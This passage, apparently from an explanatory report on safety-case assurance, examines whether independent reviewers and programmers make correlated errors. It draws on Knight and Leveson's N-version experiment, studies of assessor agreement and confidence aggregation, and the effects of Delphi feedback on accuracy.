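No correction can account for flaws that don't affect what any reviewer lists. Capture-recapture also works only for flaws that can be counted and matched between lists, such as missing hazards, so it can't be applied to two reviewers' shared opinion that the evidence as a whole is strong enough.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

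*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first large test of whether independent work produces independent errors. The question mattered in practice because some engineers proposed testing safety-critical software by writing two versions, running both on huge numbers of inputs and assuming that the output was right whenever the two agreed. Researchers had used this method in two earlier experiments, so they could not have detected an error common to both versions.

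Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program, part of a simple anti-missile system, had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work and answered their questions by email. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that a shared set wouldn't filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's.

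Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs, a tenth of the number observed. The difference was 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence. Every common fault they examined in their first analysis involved programs from both universities.

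In Knight and Leveson's experiment, about half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson also found programs that failed on the same inputs because of faults in unrelated parts of the code. Two reviewers could similarly miss the same flaw for different reasons, so comparing their notes might not reveal their common weakness. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines the faults in more detail.

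The result provoked a long dispute, mostly with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process, with students working alone on too small a problem and doing too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, and that the UCLA group had counted faults without ever testing whether failures were independent. They also pointed to a later experiment led by NASA, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The researchers ran twenty programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and again found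 that their failures were not independent. One of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in that study, so it is hard to dismiss as the work of opponents.

The critics were right that student programs of a few hundred lines are a weak basis for general claims, and Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to other programs. The existence of the correlation is better established than its strength. Nearly two decades later, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described fault correlation as debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that interest has revived now that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

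Redundancy did help in the experiment. A single version failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a group of three with majority voting failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed on about 1. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that a similar experiment can't establish independence at the failure rates aircraft require, because the tests would have to run far too long. They don't think subjective arguments for independence are strong enough to replace those tests.

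Knight and Leveson studied people writing programs, whereas reviewers read someone else's work, so reviewers' errors could be more or less correlated than the programmers' errors were. They may be more correlated because reviewers all start from the same argument, while the programmers started from a specification that left the method open.

### Where shared error comes from

**Training.** The students' shared mistakes came from common gaps in their knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis. Experience didn't obviously prevent such mistakes, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the study, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several faults that also appeared in other programs. Strigini gives a reason to expect the same of safety experts. They rely on many learned rules, often go wrong by applying a familiar rule to the wrong situation, and may not notice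 flaws of a kind they have never met. Reviewers with the same training have probably learned much the same rules.

A common standard makes reviewers look for the same things, which makes their verdicts easier to compare but doesn't help with anything the standard leaves out. Bishop and colleagues point out that IEC 61508 requires more evidence for higher safety integrity levels (SILs) but doesn't say how confident anyone should be that a system belongs in its SIL band. Two assessors who follow the standard closely can both fail to ask that question. A UCLA experiment suggests that prescriptive guidance makes independent work more alike. Six teams wrote the same flight-control program in six languages, working from a 64-page specification that laid down algorithms in detail. The researchers reported that the teams generally implemented the specification's figures by following them from top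 to bottom. This is only indirect evidence about reviewers, because a specification isn't a safety standard.

Reviewers who all read the developer's hazard log and test reports can miss the same flaw because they depend on the same source. Similarly, Kelly and Avizienis gave their programmers three specifications in different languages, all written by one person. Knight and Leveson remarked that the specifications were independent only in syntax. Adding documents may not help if they have a common weakness. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, observe that a single factor can undermine several branches of a safety argument, and that the usual tree diagram doesn't show it. For example, if one laboratory produced the data for both the valve and the pressure sensor, a fault in its methods would affect the branches for both.

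Reviewers of the same safety case all see the developer's framing, which is an argument that the system is safe. This invites confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) tested whether the notation used to write a safety argument affects how people structure it. He later described the result as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation, a popular way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, leads to confirmation bias. The experiment studied people constructing arguments, and a reviewer might be more sceptical.

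Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, gives more direct evidence about review. His company, BlackBerry QNX, prepared six assurance cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016. Each presented the same argument in two forms, a diagram for the external auditors and a probabilistic network for the company's safety engineers. All six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the engineers listed reasons the system might be unsafe and then tried to eliminate them. They found more than twenty problems that everyone had missed, and had to ask the certification body for thirteen concessions while they worked on the slower fixes.

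In one case, programmers were required to publish the results of an automatic check whenever they submitted code for review. When asked whether people followed this rule, they had always said yes, and an audit of random samples supported this. But when asked whether they could think of an occasion when someone hadn't followed it, some said that people didn't always publish new results when they resubmitted corrected code. They had been uneasy about this for some time.

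This is a developer's account of its own product, without a control group, and a fresh review by any method might have found something new. Many of the problems were minor or procedural. But the auditors, the diagram and the probabilistic network all started from the question of whether the system was safe, and none of them revealed these problems. Hobbs says the auditors could have found his examples without the new method.

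Not everyone thinks confirmation bias matters much among trained assessors. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a system safety mailing list, a teacher of logical reasoning with decades of experience wrote that he had not really seen it systematically affect how his students assessed arguments. This is a useful caution against blaming every missed flaw on bias, but it rests on one teacher's memory of his students. There was nothing wrong with the QNX programmers' reasoning, but nobody had asked them the question that would have brought out what they knew.

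The best evidence that payment can bias reviewers in the same direction comes from outside safety engineering. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell sharply, and the plants then polluted less.

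A judgment about a safety argument is harder to recheck than a pollution reading, so pressure on safety assessors could be harder to detect. Britain's nuclear regulators require a team independent of the supplier to check the software of safety systems, according to Bishop and colleagues. This requirement addresses the supplier's influence, but not the training, standards or documents that the team and the supplier have in common.

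### When consensus counts as evidence

Philosophers have also asked when agreement among scientists gives an outsider a reason to believe them. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), considers a follower who would accept whatever a guru says. Even a thousand such followers would add no evidence to the guru's word. Another person's agreement adds evidence only if that person would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. Reviewers who never confer may pass this test only partly. In the worked example, the first reviewer's acceptance is 2.4 times as likely for a sound case as for a flawed one, but by the third reviewer the ratio has fallen to 1.4.

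In *The Epistemic Significance of Consensus* (2003), Aviezer Tucker considers several explanations for agreement, including shared knowledge, pressure, common interests and common prejudice. He argues that knowledge is the more likely explanation when the group is uncoerced, large, and so varied that little else could account for its agreement.

Boaz Miller develops this approach in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013) and sets three conditions. The first is social calibration, where the members use the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms. The second is apparent consilience of evidence, where the agreement seems to rest on several different lines of evidence. The third is social diversity, where people with different backgrounds and interests share the view, which makes a common bias a less plausible explanation.

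Calibration and diversity conflict in a safety review. Two assessors who both write "SIL 3" haven't agreed if they mean different things by it, so reviewers need common definitions. These usually come from shared training and standards, which also produce shared errors. A regulator can reduce the conflict by giving reviewers the same criteria while choosing people with different specialities and showing each of them some evidence that the others haven't seen. Miller's three conditions don't give a probability that the consensus is right, and a panel can appear to meet them all even if every member relies, through different reports, on the same bad measurement.

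The licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain came closer than most to meeting the condition about evidence. Its safety case originally required the software-based protection system to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues recount that nuclear industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the wider plant then showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted the weaker claim on the basis of the development process and an extensive analysis of the code. After licensing, engineers tested the software on many realistic demands, and the results supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence.

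## How far independent assessors disagree

The experts who considered Sizewell B could not agree that its protection system met the original target. One dispute doesn't show how often assessors disagree, or by how much. To measure that, researchers have to give several assessors the same material, have the assessors work separately and compare their conclusions. A full assessment of a large safety case takes a long time, and researchers have based such comparisons on short arguments, a presentation and a few days of interviews.

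### Two readers of three safety arguments

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues searched published safety cases for faulty reasoning. Two of the researchers separately read the same three cases. The first two cases came from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. One supported a plan to reduce the minimum vertical distance between aircraft, and the other was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering all of the organisation's airspace. The third claimed that a store for radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland, would meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years.

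Each reader highlighted the passages he thought faulty and noted why. The two then combined their notes and agreed on which comments identified real fallacies. The table gives their counts. The researchers counted a shared finding only once in the total, so the number found by both can be calculated from the other columns.

| Safety case | Reader A | Reader B | Found by both | Different fallacies in total |
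|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Opalinus Clay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 28 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

The Opalinus total is 2 because the readers later agreed that one of A's three findings was valid reasoning. Both readers had found 8 of the 45 remaining fallacies, or about 18%.

Part of the gap comes from how the two readers counted. The vertical separation argument repeated one weak inference fifteen times. Reader B flagged every occurrence, while reader A flagged the first few and ignored the rest. If the repeated inference counts as a single fallacy, A found 24, B found 12, and 5 of the 31 different fallacies (16%) were on both lists. A common counting rule would therefore have removed the largest difference in the tallies but left the overlap as low as before.

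The readers also differed over language. In the vertical separation argument, each found two passages ambiguous or misleading, with no overlap between them. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that the two had trouble agreeing on what counts as ambiguous. Reader A found more kinds of fallacy than B, perhaps because A had more experience with logic. They did agree about some plain omissions, such as the whole-airspace arguments' failure to consider what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next area.

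When the readers compared notes, they dropped only one entry from the published tallies. Most of their differences therefore look like problems that one reader had missed and accepted once the other pointed them out. That is encouraging for combining two reviewers' lists, though it is also easier to accept a colleague's objection than to argue that the reasoning was sound.

The capture-recapture method roughly estimates how many fallacies both readers missed. One reader listed 24 and the other 12, with 5 in common, which gives an estimate of about 58 fallacies in total, of which the readers found 31. The estimate could be far off because it rests on only five shared findings, and it is too high if each reader tended to catch the kinds of fallacy the other missed.

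Both readers still thought the Opalinus Clay case was the most convincing of the three, even though they had mostly found different faults. A regulator who had asked them only which argument was best would have recorded perfect agreement.

The study is a limited measure of disagreement. Greenwell and colleagues used a second reader to get a more complete list of fallacies, not to test consistency. Both readers were co-authors. They chose cases that people without expert knowledge of the field could follow, and in the two Eurocontrol cases they read only the diagrams of the argument, which filled nine pages and two pages. They judged the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe. Their own consensus decided what counted as a fallacy, so there was no independent list to check it against. Professional assessors who know the field might find more of the same fallacies as each other, or might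 miss more of the same ones.

### Twelve experts and one safety function

Judging a probability of failure from mixed evidence is probably harder for a reviewer than finding faults in an argument. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) describe an experiment in which they asked twelve experts to judge the probability that one safety function would fail on demand. The experts came from several European countries and a range of backgrounds. All were familiar with safety-rated systems, and some had spent many years developing or assessing them.

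The experts gave their judgments in four phases:

1. They heard a 20-minute presentation about a safety-critical system and how its developers had implemented the function. The material came from a public case study produced by Cemsis, a European nuclear research project.
2. Each expert could ask for more information and received it individually, if it was available.
3. The organisers presented to the whole group everything they had given to individuals in the second phase.
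4. The experts could discuss their decisions with one another in a Delphi phase (Delphi is a method of repeated judgments with group feedback).

The experts seemed to fall into two groups. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were together about 90% confident that it reached SIL 2 or better, which means that it fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands. Yet the mean of their probability distribution was 0.01, the border between SIL 2 and SIL 1.

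These two results are compatible because the remaining 10% of belief can lie at much higher failure rates. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 90% chance that the system fails on 2 in 1,000 demands and a 10% chance that it fails on 8 in 100. The mean is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.08, or about 0.01, and about four-fifths of it comes from the unlikely bad case. The operator of a plant needs to know the mean because it is the expert's probability that the system will fail on the next demand.

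Two assessors can therefore have the same confidence in a SIL and still disagree about the risk. If an assessor states only "I am 90% confident of SIL 2 or better", the mean probability of failure on demand could be as low as 0.001, if the system is otherwise perfect and the remaining 10% of probability lies just above the SIL 2 limit of 0.01. It could also be as high as 0.109, by the same worst-case reasoning that Bishop and colleagues applied to 99% confidence. The higher figure is about a hundred times the lower one and too high for any SIL.

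Because of the three doubters, the panel's answer depends on how an analyst combines the judgments. Bloomfield and colleagues don't state the doubters' figures in the text. If each of the three had put the mean failure probability at 0.1, a plain average over all twelve experts would be about 0.03, well inside SIL 1. If they had put it at 0.5, the average would be 0.13, too high for any SIL. In either case the median would support SIL 2, because it falls among the nine experts who broadly agreed and the doubters barely affect it.

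Nobody knows the true failure rate of the safety function, so the experiment can't show which group was right. The nine may have overlooked a weakness that the three saw, or the three may have been reacting to how little anyone can learn from a short presentation. Bloomfield and colleagues also don't discuss whether the doubters held their view from the first phase or formed it later, which would help show whether the information or the discussion changed people's minds. By the last phase the judgments were no longer independent.

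Twelve people are also too few to show how common such doubters are. Even if the experts were a random sample of European assessors, which they probably weren't, three out of twelve would be compatible with anything from about 5% to 57% of assessors taking the same view. Bloomfield and colleagues say the main point of the experiment, for their purposes, was to make it more plausible that experts' beliefs about failure rates are lopsided, with a long tail towards high values. The experiment supports that, and it also shows that a quarter of a well-qualified group can reject what the rest accept with 90% confidence.

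### Ratings of software processes

Some assessors infer a SIL from how well the developers followed a standard. Bloomfield and colleagues list this among the usual methods but say it lacks validation and calibration. A study of assessors who rate development processes is therefore relevant, although those assessors weren't judging safety.

*Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, by El Emam, Briand and Smith, uses data from a 1996 assessment at a British aircraft company. SPICE was an international project to develop a standard for assessing software processes. The assessors looked at fifteen processes, such as software testing and peer review, in a department that wrote software for test rigs, which engineers use to check an aircraft's electronics before fitting them. For each process, one assessor from inside the company and one from outside interviewed a member of staff together.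 Each took notes and separately rated a series of practices as fully, largely, partially or not adequate. They then discussed their ratings and settled on a joint one.

Agreement ranged from perfect to worse than chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 1 for four of the fifteen processes and −0.13 for the worst, with a median of 0.70. El Emam and colleagues required a kappa significantly above 0.4, a threshold they took from a table commonly used in other fields and described as provisional. Nine processes met this requirement.

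They also recalculated agreement after merging the four grades into two, combining "fully" with "largely" and "partially" with "not". The table shows seven of the processes.

| Process | Agreement, four grades | Kappa, four grades | Agreement, two grades | Kappa, two grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manage resources and schedule | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Develop software requirements | 95% | 0.87 | 100% | 1.00 |
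| Integrate and test software | 94% | 0.65 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Perform peer reviews | 74% | 0.50 | 96% | 0.48 |
| Implement software design | 57% | 0.33 | 88% | 0.68 |
| Perform quality assurance | 52% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.19 |
| Maintain system and software | 16% | −0.13 | 55% | 0.20 |

Software integration and testing fell below the kappa threshold although the assessors differed on only one of eighteen ratings. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the ratings are the same grade, as they were here, so the result reflects this limitation more than any real dispute. For the implementation of the design, much of the disagreement was between neighbouring grades. Agreement rose from 57% to 88% when the assessors only had to say which half of the scale a practice belonged in.

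Merging the grades didn't improve agreement on quality assurance in the same way. Raw agreement rose, as it must when there are fewer ways to differ, but kappa fell from 0.28 to 0.19. For many practices, the assessors disagreed about whether the grade belonged in the upper or lower half of the scale.

In three of the six processes that failed, one assessor consistently rated lower than the other. For maintenance, the stricter assessor was the insider, a senior manager who was the company's chief systems designer. For quality assurance and for the definition of the company's processes, it was the outsider, the same person both times. The insider who rated quality assurance thought that his higher ratings were more accurate, because he knew things that the staff hadn't mentioned in the interview. El Emam and colleagues interpret this as bias in favour of his organisation. But he may also have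 been better informed, and without an independent measure of the correct ratings, the gap doesn't show whose were wrong.

The study leaves out a large source of disagreement, the gathering of evidence. Both assessors sat in the same interview and shared the questions, so the figures cover only how they rated the same evidence. Assessors who chose their own questions and interviewed different people would probably differ more. On the other hand, pairing an insider with an outsider may produce more disagreement than pairing two outsiders with the same training. El Emam and colleagues' guidelines for such studies recommend matching the assessors on training and experience.

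The perfect scores are also weaker evidence that the ratings were right because the assessors shared an interview, and a mistaken answer from a member of staff could have misled both in the same way. El Emam and colleagues call the nine processes that passed "reliable" when the individual assessor is the source of error, and their data support no broader claim.

Three outside and five inside assessors shared the work, so a process may have scored badly because of who rated it. All the data come from one assessment of one company, and the results for twelve of the fifteen processes are each based on a single project and 13 to 21 ratings. Two of the processes also passed the threshold in an earlier study, which slightly supports the findings for those two.

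### How assessors come to differ

Assessors may differ first in what they examine. *Safety Demonstration* (Hauge, Katta and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with nuclear regulators and the organisations that support them. Assessors of digital control systems often have too much documentation and too little time to examine everything. They have to decide what to leave out, which methods to use, how to weigh different kinds of evidence and when to stop. The interviews also showed that regulators have no common approach. Some check compliance with detailed requirements, some ask whether the operator has met stated objectives, some assess a safety case, and some review the project's documents and expect to find them convincing wherever they look.

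Selective reading alone can make assessors appear to disagree a lot. Suppose a safety case contains 100 flaws spread evenly through its documents. Two assessors each read 40% of the documents, chosen separately, and find every flaw in what they read. On average, each finds 40 flaws, both find 16 of these, and together they find 64. Only a quarter of the flaws they report are on both lists, although neither assessor made a mistake. If they had followed the same guidance on priorities and read the same 40%, their lists would have matched exactly, but 60 flaws would have gone unnoticed instead of 36. A regulator who wants two assessors to find as many flaws as possible should therefore divide the documents between them and expect less overlap.

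Assessors may weigh the same evidence differently. Nair and colleagues interviewed experts and found that the experts' opinions depended on factors such as the techniques used, the people involved and how the team had produced the evidence. From these interviews, they developed a method that assigns each factor a weight. In their example of a hazard log, the process that produced the log has a weight of 0.6, and the people and the tools have 0.2 each.

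Suppose two assessors agree that the process deserves 9 out of 10, and the people and the tools 4 each. If one gives the process a weight of 0.6, the simple weighted average is 7.0. If the other thinks people matter most, and gives them 0.6 and the process 0.2, the average is 5.0. They agree on the facts about the hazard log, but one might accept it and the other ask for more work. Nair and colleagues combine the judgments in a more complicated way, but someone still has to choose the weights. They evaluated their method with a questionnaire based on the Technology Acceptance Model, which measures whether users find a tool useful and easy to use. That is a reasonable first test, but it doesn't show whether two assessors who use the tool reach the same answer.

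Assessors' roles also affect how far they agree. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes an auditor who concentrates on whether the developers followed the required process, and a technical evaluator who wants to understand how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Patrick Graydon's argument that people may misunderstand a safety case if its writers had a different idea of what safety cases are for. They are less pessimistic, but they recommend that each assessment end with a "sentencing statement", in which the assessor explains how they understand the system, what evidence could disprove the claim, which doubts they explored and how they dealt with possible biases. A regulator could compare two such statements about the same system to see where the assessors' reasoning differed, which conflicting verdicts alone would not show.

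Finally, assessors may use the same scale differently. Bloomfield and colleagues note that engineers use a SIL to express both the failure probability they think most likely and how sure they are. They also describe a rule of thumb by which safety assessors may treat a system as SIL 1 when the evidence points to SIL 2, because of the uncertainties. In their model of an assessor's belief, the most likely failure probability is 0.003, in the middle of SIL 2. If the assessor is less than about 67% confident that the system is SIL 2 or better, the mean lies in SIL 1. Two assessors with identical beliefs could then report different SILs if one used the most likely value and the other the mean. Assessors with different beliefs can also report the same SIL, as when an optimistic assessor who discounts for uncertainty and a more pessimistic one who doesn't both choose SIL 1.

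### Small differences in large arguments

Most of these studies concern a single judgment or a short argument. A full safety case contains many judgments, and a method that combines them can turn small differences between assessors into large ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider how to calculate confidence in the top claim from confidence in the evidence below it. One of their methods multiplies the individual confidences. The other, which is more cautious, subtracts the sum of the individual doubts from 100%.

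Suppose a claim depends on sixteen pieces of evidence, all of which have to hold. One assessor is 99% confident in each piece, and another is 95% confident.

| Confidence in each piece | Top claim, by multiplying | Top claim, by adding doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 85% | 84% |
| 95% | 44% | 20% |

The assessors would seem to agree that any single piece of evidence is very strong. But one thinks the claim at the top of the argument is probably true, while the other thinks it is more likely unproven than not. The second assessor's answer also changes with the method, from 44% to 20%. Bloomfield and Rushby don't regard either method as the correct one, and they let analysts adjust the result by hand.

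They write that people's confidence in evidence "may vary greatly with different assessors or circumstances", so the inputs to the calculation may be unstable. They cite *Noise*, a general book on variability in human judgment, rather than an experiment with assurance cases. They therefore advise against taking the final number at face value and use it mainly to compare the strong and weak parts of an argument.

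Bloomfield and Rushby put more trust in a yes-or-no judgment of whether the argument is sound. An argument passes if every step has a convincing justification and every piece of evidence is weighty enough to cross a threshold. They hope this will make assessments independent of the "vagaries of individual assessors", though they describe their work as still in progress. Clear rules about what a step must contain could well remove some disagreement, particularly disputes about ambiguous wording like those Greenwell and colleagues' readers had. But people still have to decide whether a justification is convincing and whether evidence crosses the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, assessors who are 91% and 99% confident give the same verdict, while assessors who are 89% and 91% confident give opposite ones. A yes-or-no verdict therefore hides some differences and exaggerates others, as the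 merged grades did in the SPICE study.

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) use disagreement as an input in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, which labels each basic claim in an argument true, false or uncertain. They start from earlier research on risk, in which knowledge counts as strong only if experts broadly agree, the assumptions are very reasonable, there are enough reliable data and people understand the phenomena well. If a panel agreed on the basis of poor data, its knowledge wouldn't count as strong.

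For assurance cases, Hafver and colleagues replace these conditions with their own. The evidence must point consistently in one direction, and someone must have actively looked for evidence against the claim. The interpretation of the evidence must be uncontroversial, its source trustworthy or independently checked, and the methods recognised and correctly applied. A claim that fails any of these conditions is uncertain unless there is a reliable way to enforce it or to detect when it stops being true. Uncertainty about a basic claim generally carries up to the top claim, and they argue that nobody should accept an argument while any uncertainty remains.

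One example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. Its developers want to claim that it performs as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. Tests show that the tool matches experts who look at the same photographs, but experts might find more cracks when they inspect the structure itself. Nobody has settled that doubt, so the top claim stays uncertain however well the tool did in the tests.

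If the same rules were applied to the panel of twelve, the SIL 2 claim would probably count as uncertain, because three qualified experts rejected an interpretation that the other nine accepted. Someone would then have to find out what worried those three, whereas an average would have hidden their doubts. Assessors would still have to decide how much dissent makes an interpretation controversial, and two assessors could decide differently. Hafver and colleagues say they have not yet tested the method on real cases.

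## What Delphi and group discussion do to accuracy

When assessors disagree, the usual next step is to let them compare and revise their views. The twelve experts who judged a safety function for Bloomfield and colleagues did this only in the last phase. Comparing views nearly always brings people closer to agreement, but whether it also makes their judgments more accurate depends on who changes their mind and why.

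The Delphi method, developed by researchers at RAND in the 1950s, is the best-known way to organise the exchange. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes three features: members answer anonymously, a facilitator sends them a summary of everyone's answers between rounds, and the group's answer is a statistic of the final individual answers, usually the median. Dalkey wanted to avoid meetings in which talkative members dominate, much of the talk is irrelevant and people feel pressure to conform.

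### One claim over three rounds

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the shutdown valve fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, as its safety case claims. A facilitator sends five assessors the same test records and asks each of them privately how many times the valve would fail in 10,000 demands. The claim holds if the answer is below 10. The facilitator then sends everyone the median of the five estimates and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half. Each assessor may revise, and the facilitator repeats the process once more. These estimates are invented:

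| Failures in 10,000 demands | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Assessor B | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Assessor C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Assessor D | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Assessor E | 60 | 20 | 8 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Plain average | 15.4 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Highest divided by lowest | 60 | 6.7 | 2 |

Suppose the valve really fails 40 times in 10,000 demands, which nobody on the panel knows. The estimates start a factor of 60 apart and end within a factor of 2, but the median is 8 times too low in every round. The plain average moves further from the true value, falling from 15.4, which is too high for the claim to hold, to 5.4, which supports it, although nobody has tested the valve in the meantime.

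Assessor E's first estimate, 60, was the closest to the truth. The other four never learned that anyone had said 60, because the facilitator sent them only the median, 5, and the quartiles, 3 and 8. E saw that her estimate was far outside that range and revised it towards the group's, which made it less accurate. The final report could truthfully say that all five assessors agreed that the valve meets its target.

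If the valve really failed 5 times in 10,000 demands, the same three rounds would have corrected A and E, and the panel would have been exactly right. The estimates are identical in both cases, so researchers have to run panels on questions with known answers to find out which outcome is more common.

### RAND's tests on questions with known answers

Dalkey's team ran Delphi experiments in 1968 with students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The questions came from almanacs, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to make an informed guess, which Dalkey thought was a fair model of expert opinion. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people answered about 350 questions in all. In the basic design, a group answered twenty questions, saw the median and quartiles of its answers to each, and answered again.

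In Dalkey's experiments, first-round answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After feedback, the answers converged and the medians generally became more accurate. His main comparison covers 220 questions.

| Group median after feedback | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 89 | 40% |
| Unchanged | 80 | 36% |
| Less accurate | 51 | 23% |

An improvement this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance, and losses did not outnumber gains in any of the eleven groups. Dalkey had already reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that accuracy increases with iteration. It does on average, but more than a third of the medians that changed got worse. The improvement was also much smaller than the convergence.

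In the RAND data, the average error rose in a straight line with the spread of first-round answers, which people gave before seeing anyone else's. Spread was a weak guide to the error on any single question, though. The correlation between the two was 0.26, so spread accounted for only about 7% of the variation in accuracy. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, found a significantly stronger correlation when eight groups of about twenty people made short-range predictions. Agreement among people who haven't conferred is therefore some evidence that they are right, and it may be stronger evidence on some kinds of question than on others.

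In the second round, a given spread of estimates went with a larger error than it had in the first. Dalkey concluded that the estimates had converged too much. A regulator who had learned from independent estimates how far to trust close agreement would put too much trust in the same level of agreement from a Delphi panel.

Convergence alone can't explain why the medians improved, because a median doesn't change when people move towards it without crossing it. Dalkey therefore separated the "holdouts", who kept their first answer to a question, from the "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts had been more accurate in the first round, so when the swingers moved towards the group's average, they pulled it towards the holdouts and closer to the truth.

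A panel's average moves towards the members who change their estimates least, which improves accuracy only if those members are better informed. Suppose a valve fails on 1 in 100 demands. Four of ten assessors say 1 in 250 and won't change their minds, and the other six say 1 in 10,000. The geometric mean of their estimates is 4.4 failures in 10,000. If the six move halfway towards that mean on a log scale, the panel's mean rises to 6.8 in 10,000, which is better but still far too low. If instead the four who won't move say 1 in 10,000, and the six who say 1 in 250 move halfway, the mean falls from 9.1 to 5.9 in 10,000.

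In Dalkey's data, the distance between a person's answer and the median was by far the strongest influence on how much that person changed their answer. Distance from the true answer also had an effect, but a weaker one. Among people equally far from the median, those who were more wrong tended to change their answers more. He took this as a sign that the participants had some knowledge that their first answers hadn't used. He also found that when the first median was already very accurate, feedback on average made it worse.

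### Panels that follow a false median

Panelists are strongly drawn to the median, so it matters what happens when the median is wrong. Several researchers have tested this by deliberately giving their panels false information.

In 1971, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant reported a Delphi study of what a school of education should aim for. They told participants that the group had given a high rating to a goal it had actually rated low. In the next round, the participants rated that goal above average.

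In another experiment, a class at Northwestern University planned an imaginary transport project and rated nine goals on a nine-point scale. After the first round, the organisers showed the class a doctored chart for one goal, keeping construction and operating costs down, with an average markedly different from the real one. They had picked this goal because opinion on it seemed settled, and they expected the false result to surprise participants. Several people moved their ratings towards the false average. After the organisers showed the real second-round results, the ratings went most of the way back but stayed slightly lower for the rest of the exercise.

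Goal ratings have no known correct answer, so these studies show influence but not error. A later experiment used questions with right answers. Participants with a background in mathematics estimated the areas of irregular shapes, which was well within their ability, but most still moved towards a false group result. In another study, officers answered a questionnaire about values. Manipulated statistics pushed their opinions in the intended direction, and extra rounds strengthened the effect.

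The median in a Delphi panel can be wrong even when the facilitator reports it honestly. If most of the members relied on the same bad test report, the first-round median is wrong, and it pulls the other members toward it just as an invented one would. The facilitator sees the spread of answers narrow in either case.

### Sackman's critique and the evidence since

The most thorough attack on Delphi came from inside RAND. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, argued that the method produces "specious" consensus. Panellists who see the median have in effect been told the "correct" answer, and moving towards it is easiest. Holdouts also know that further disagreement may bring another tedious round of the same questionnaire. Sackman thought authentic consensus comes from people educating one another and arguing the issues out.

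He compared Delphi with experiments that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran in the 1930s. A fixed point of light in a dark room seems to drift, and people who watch it alone give quite different estimates of how far it moves. When they hear one another's estimates, they settle on a common figure within a few rounds, even though the light hasn't moved.

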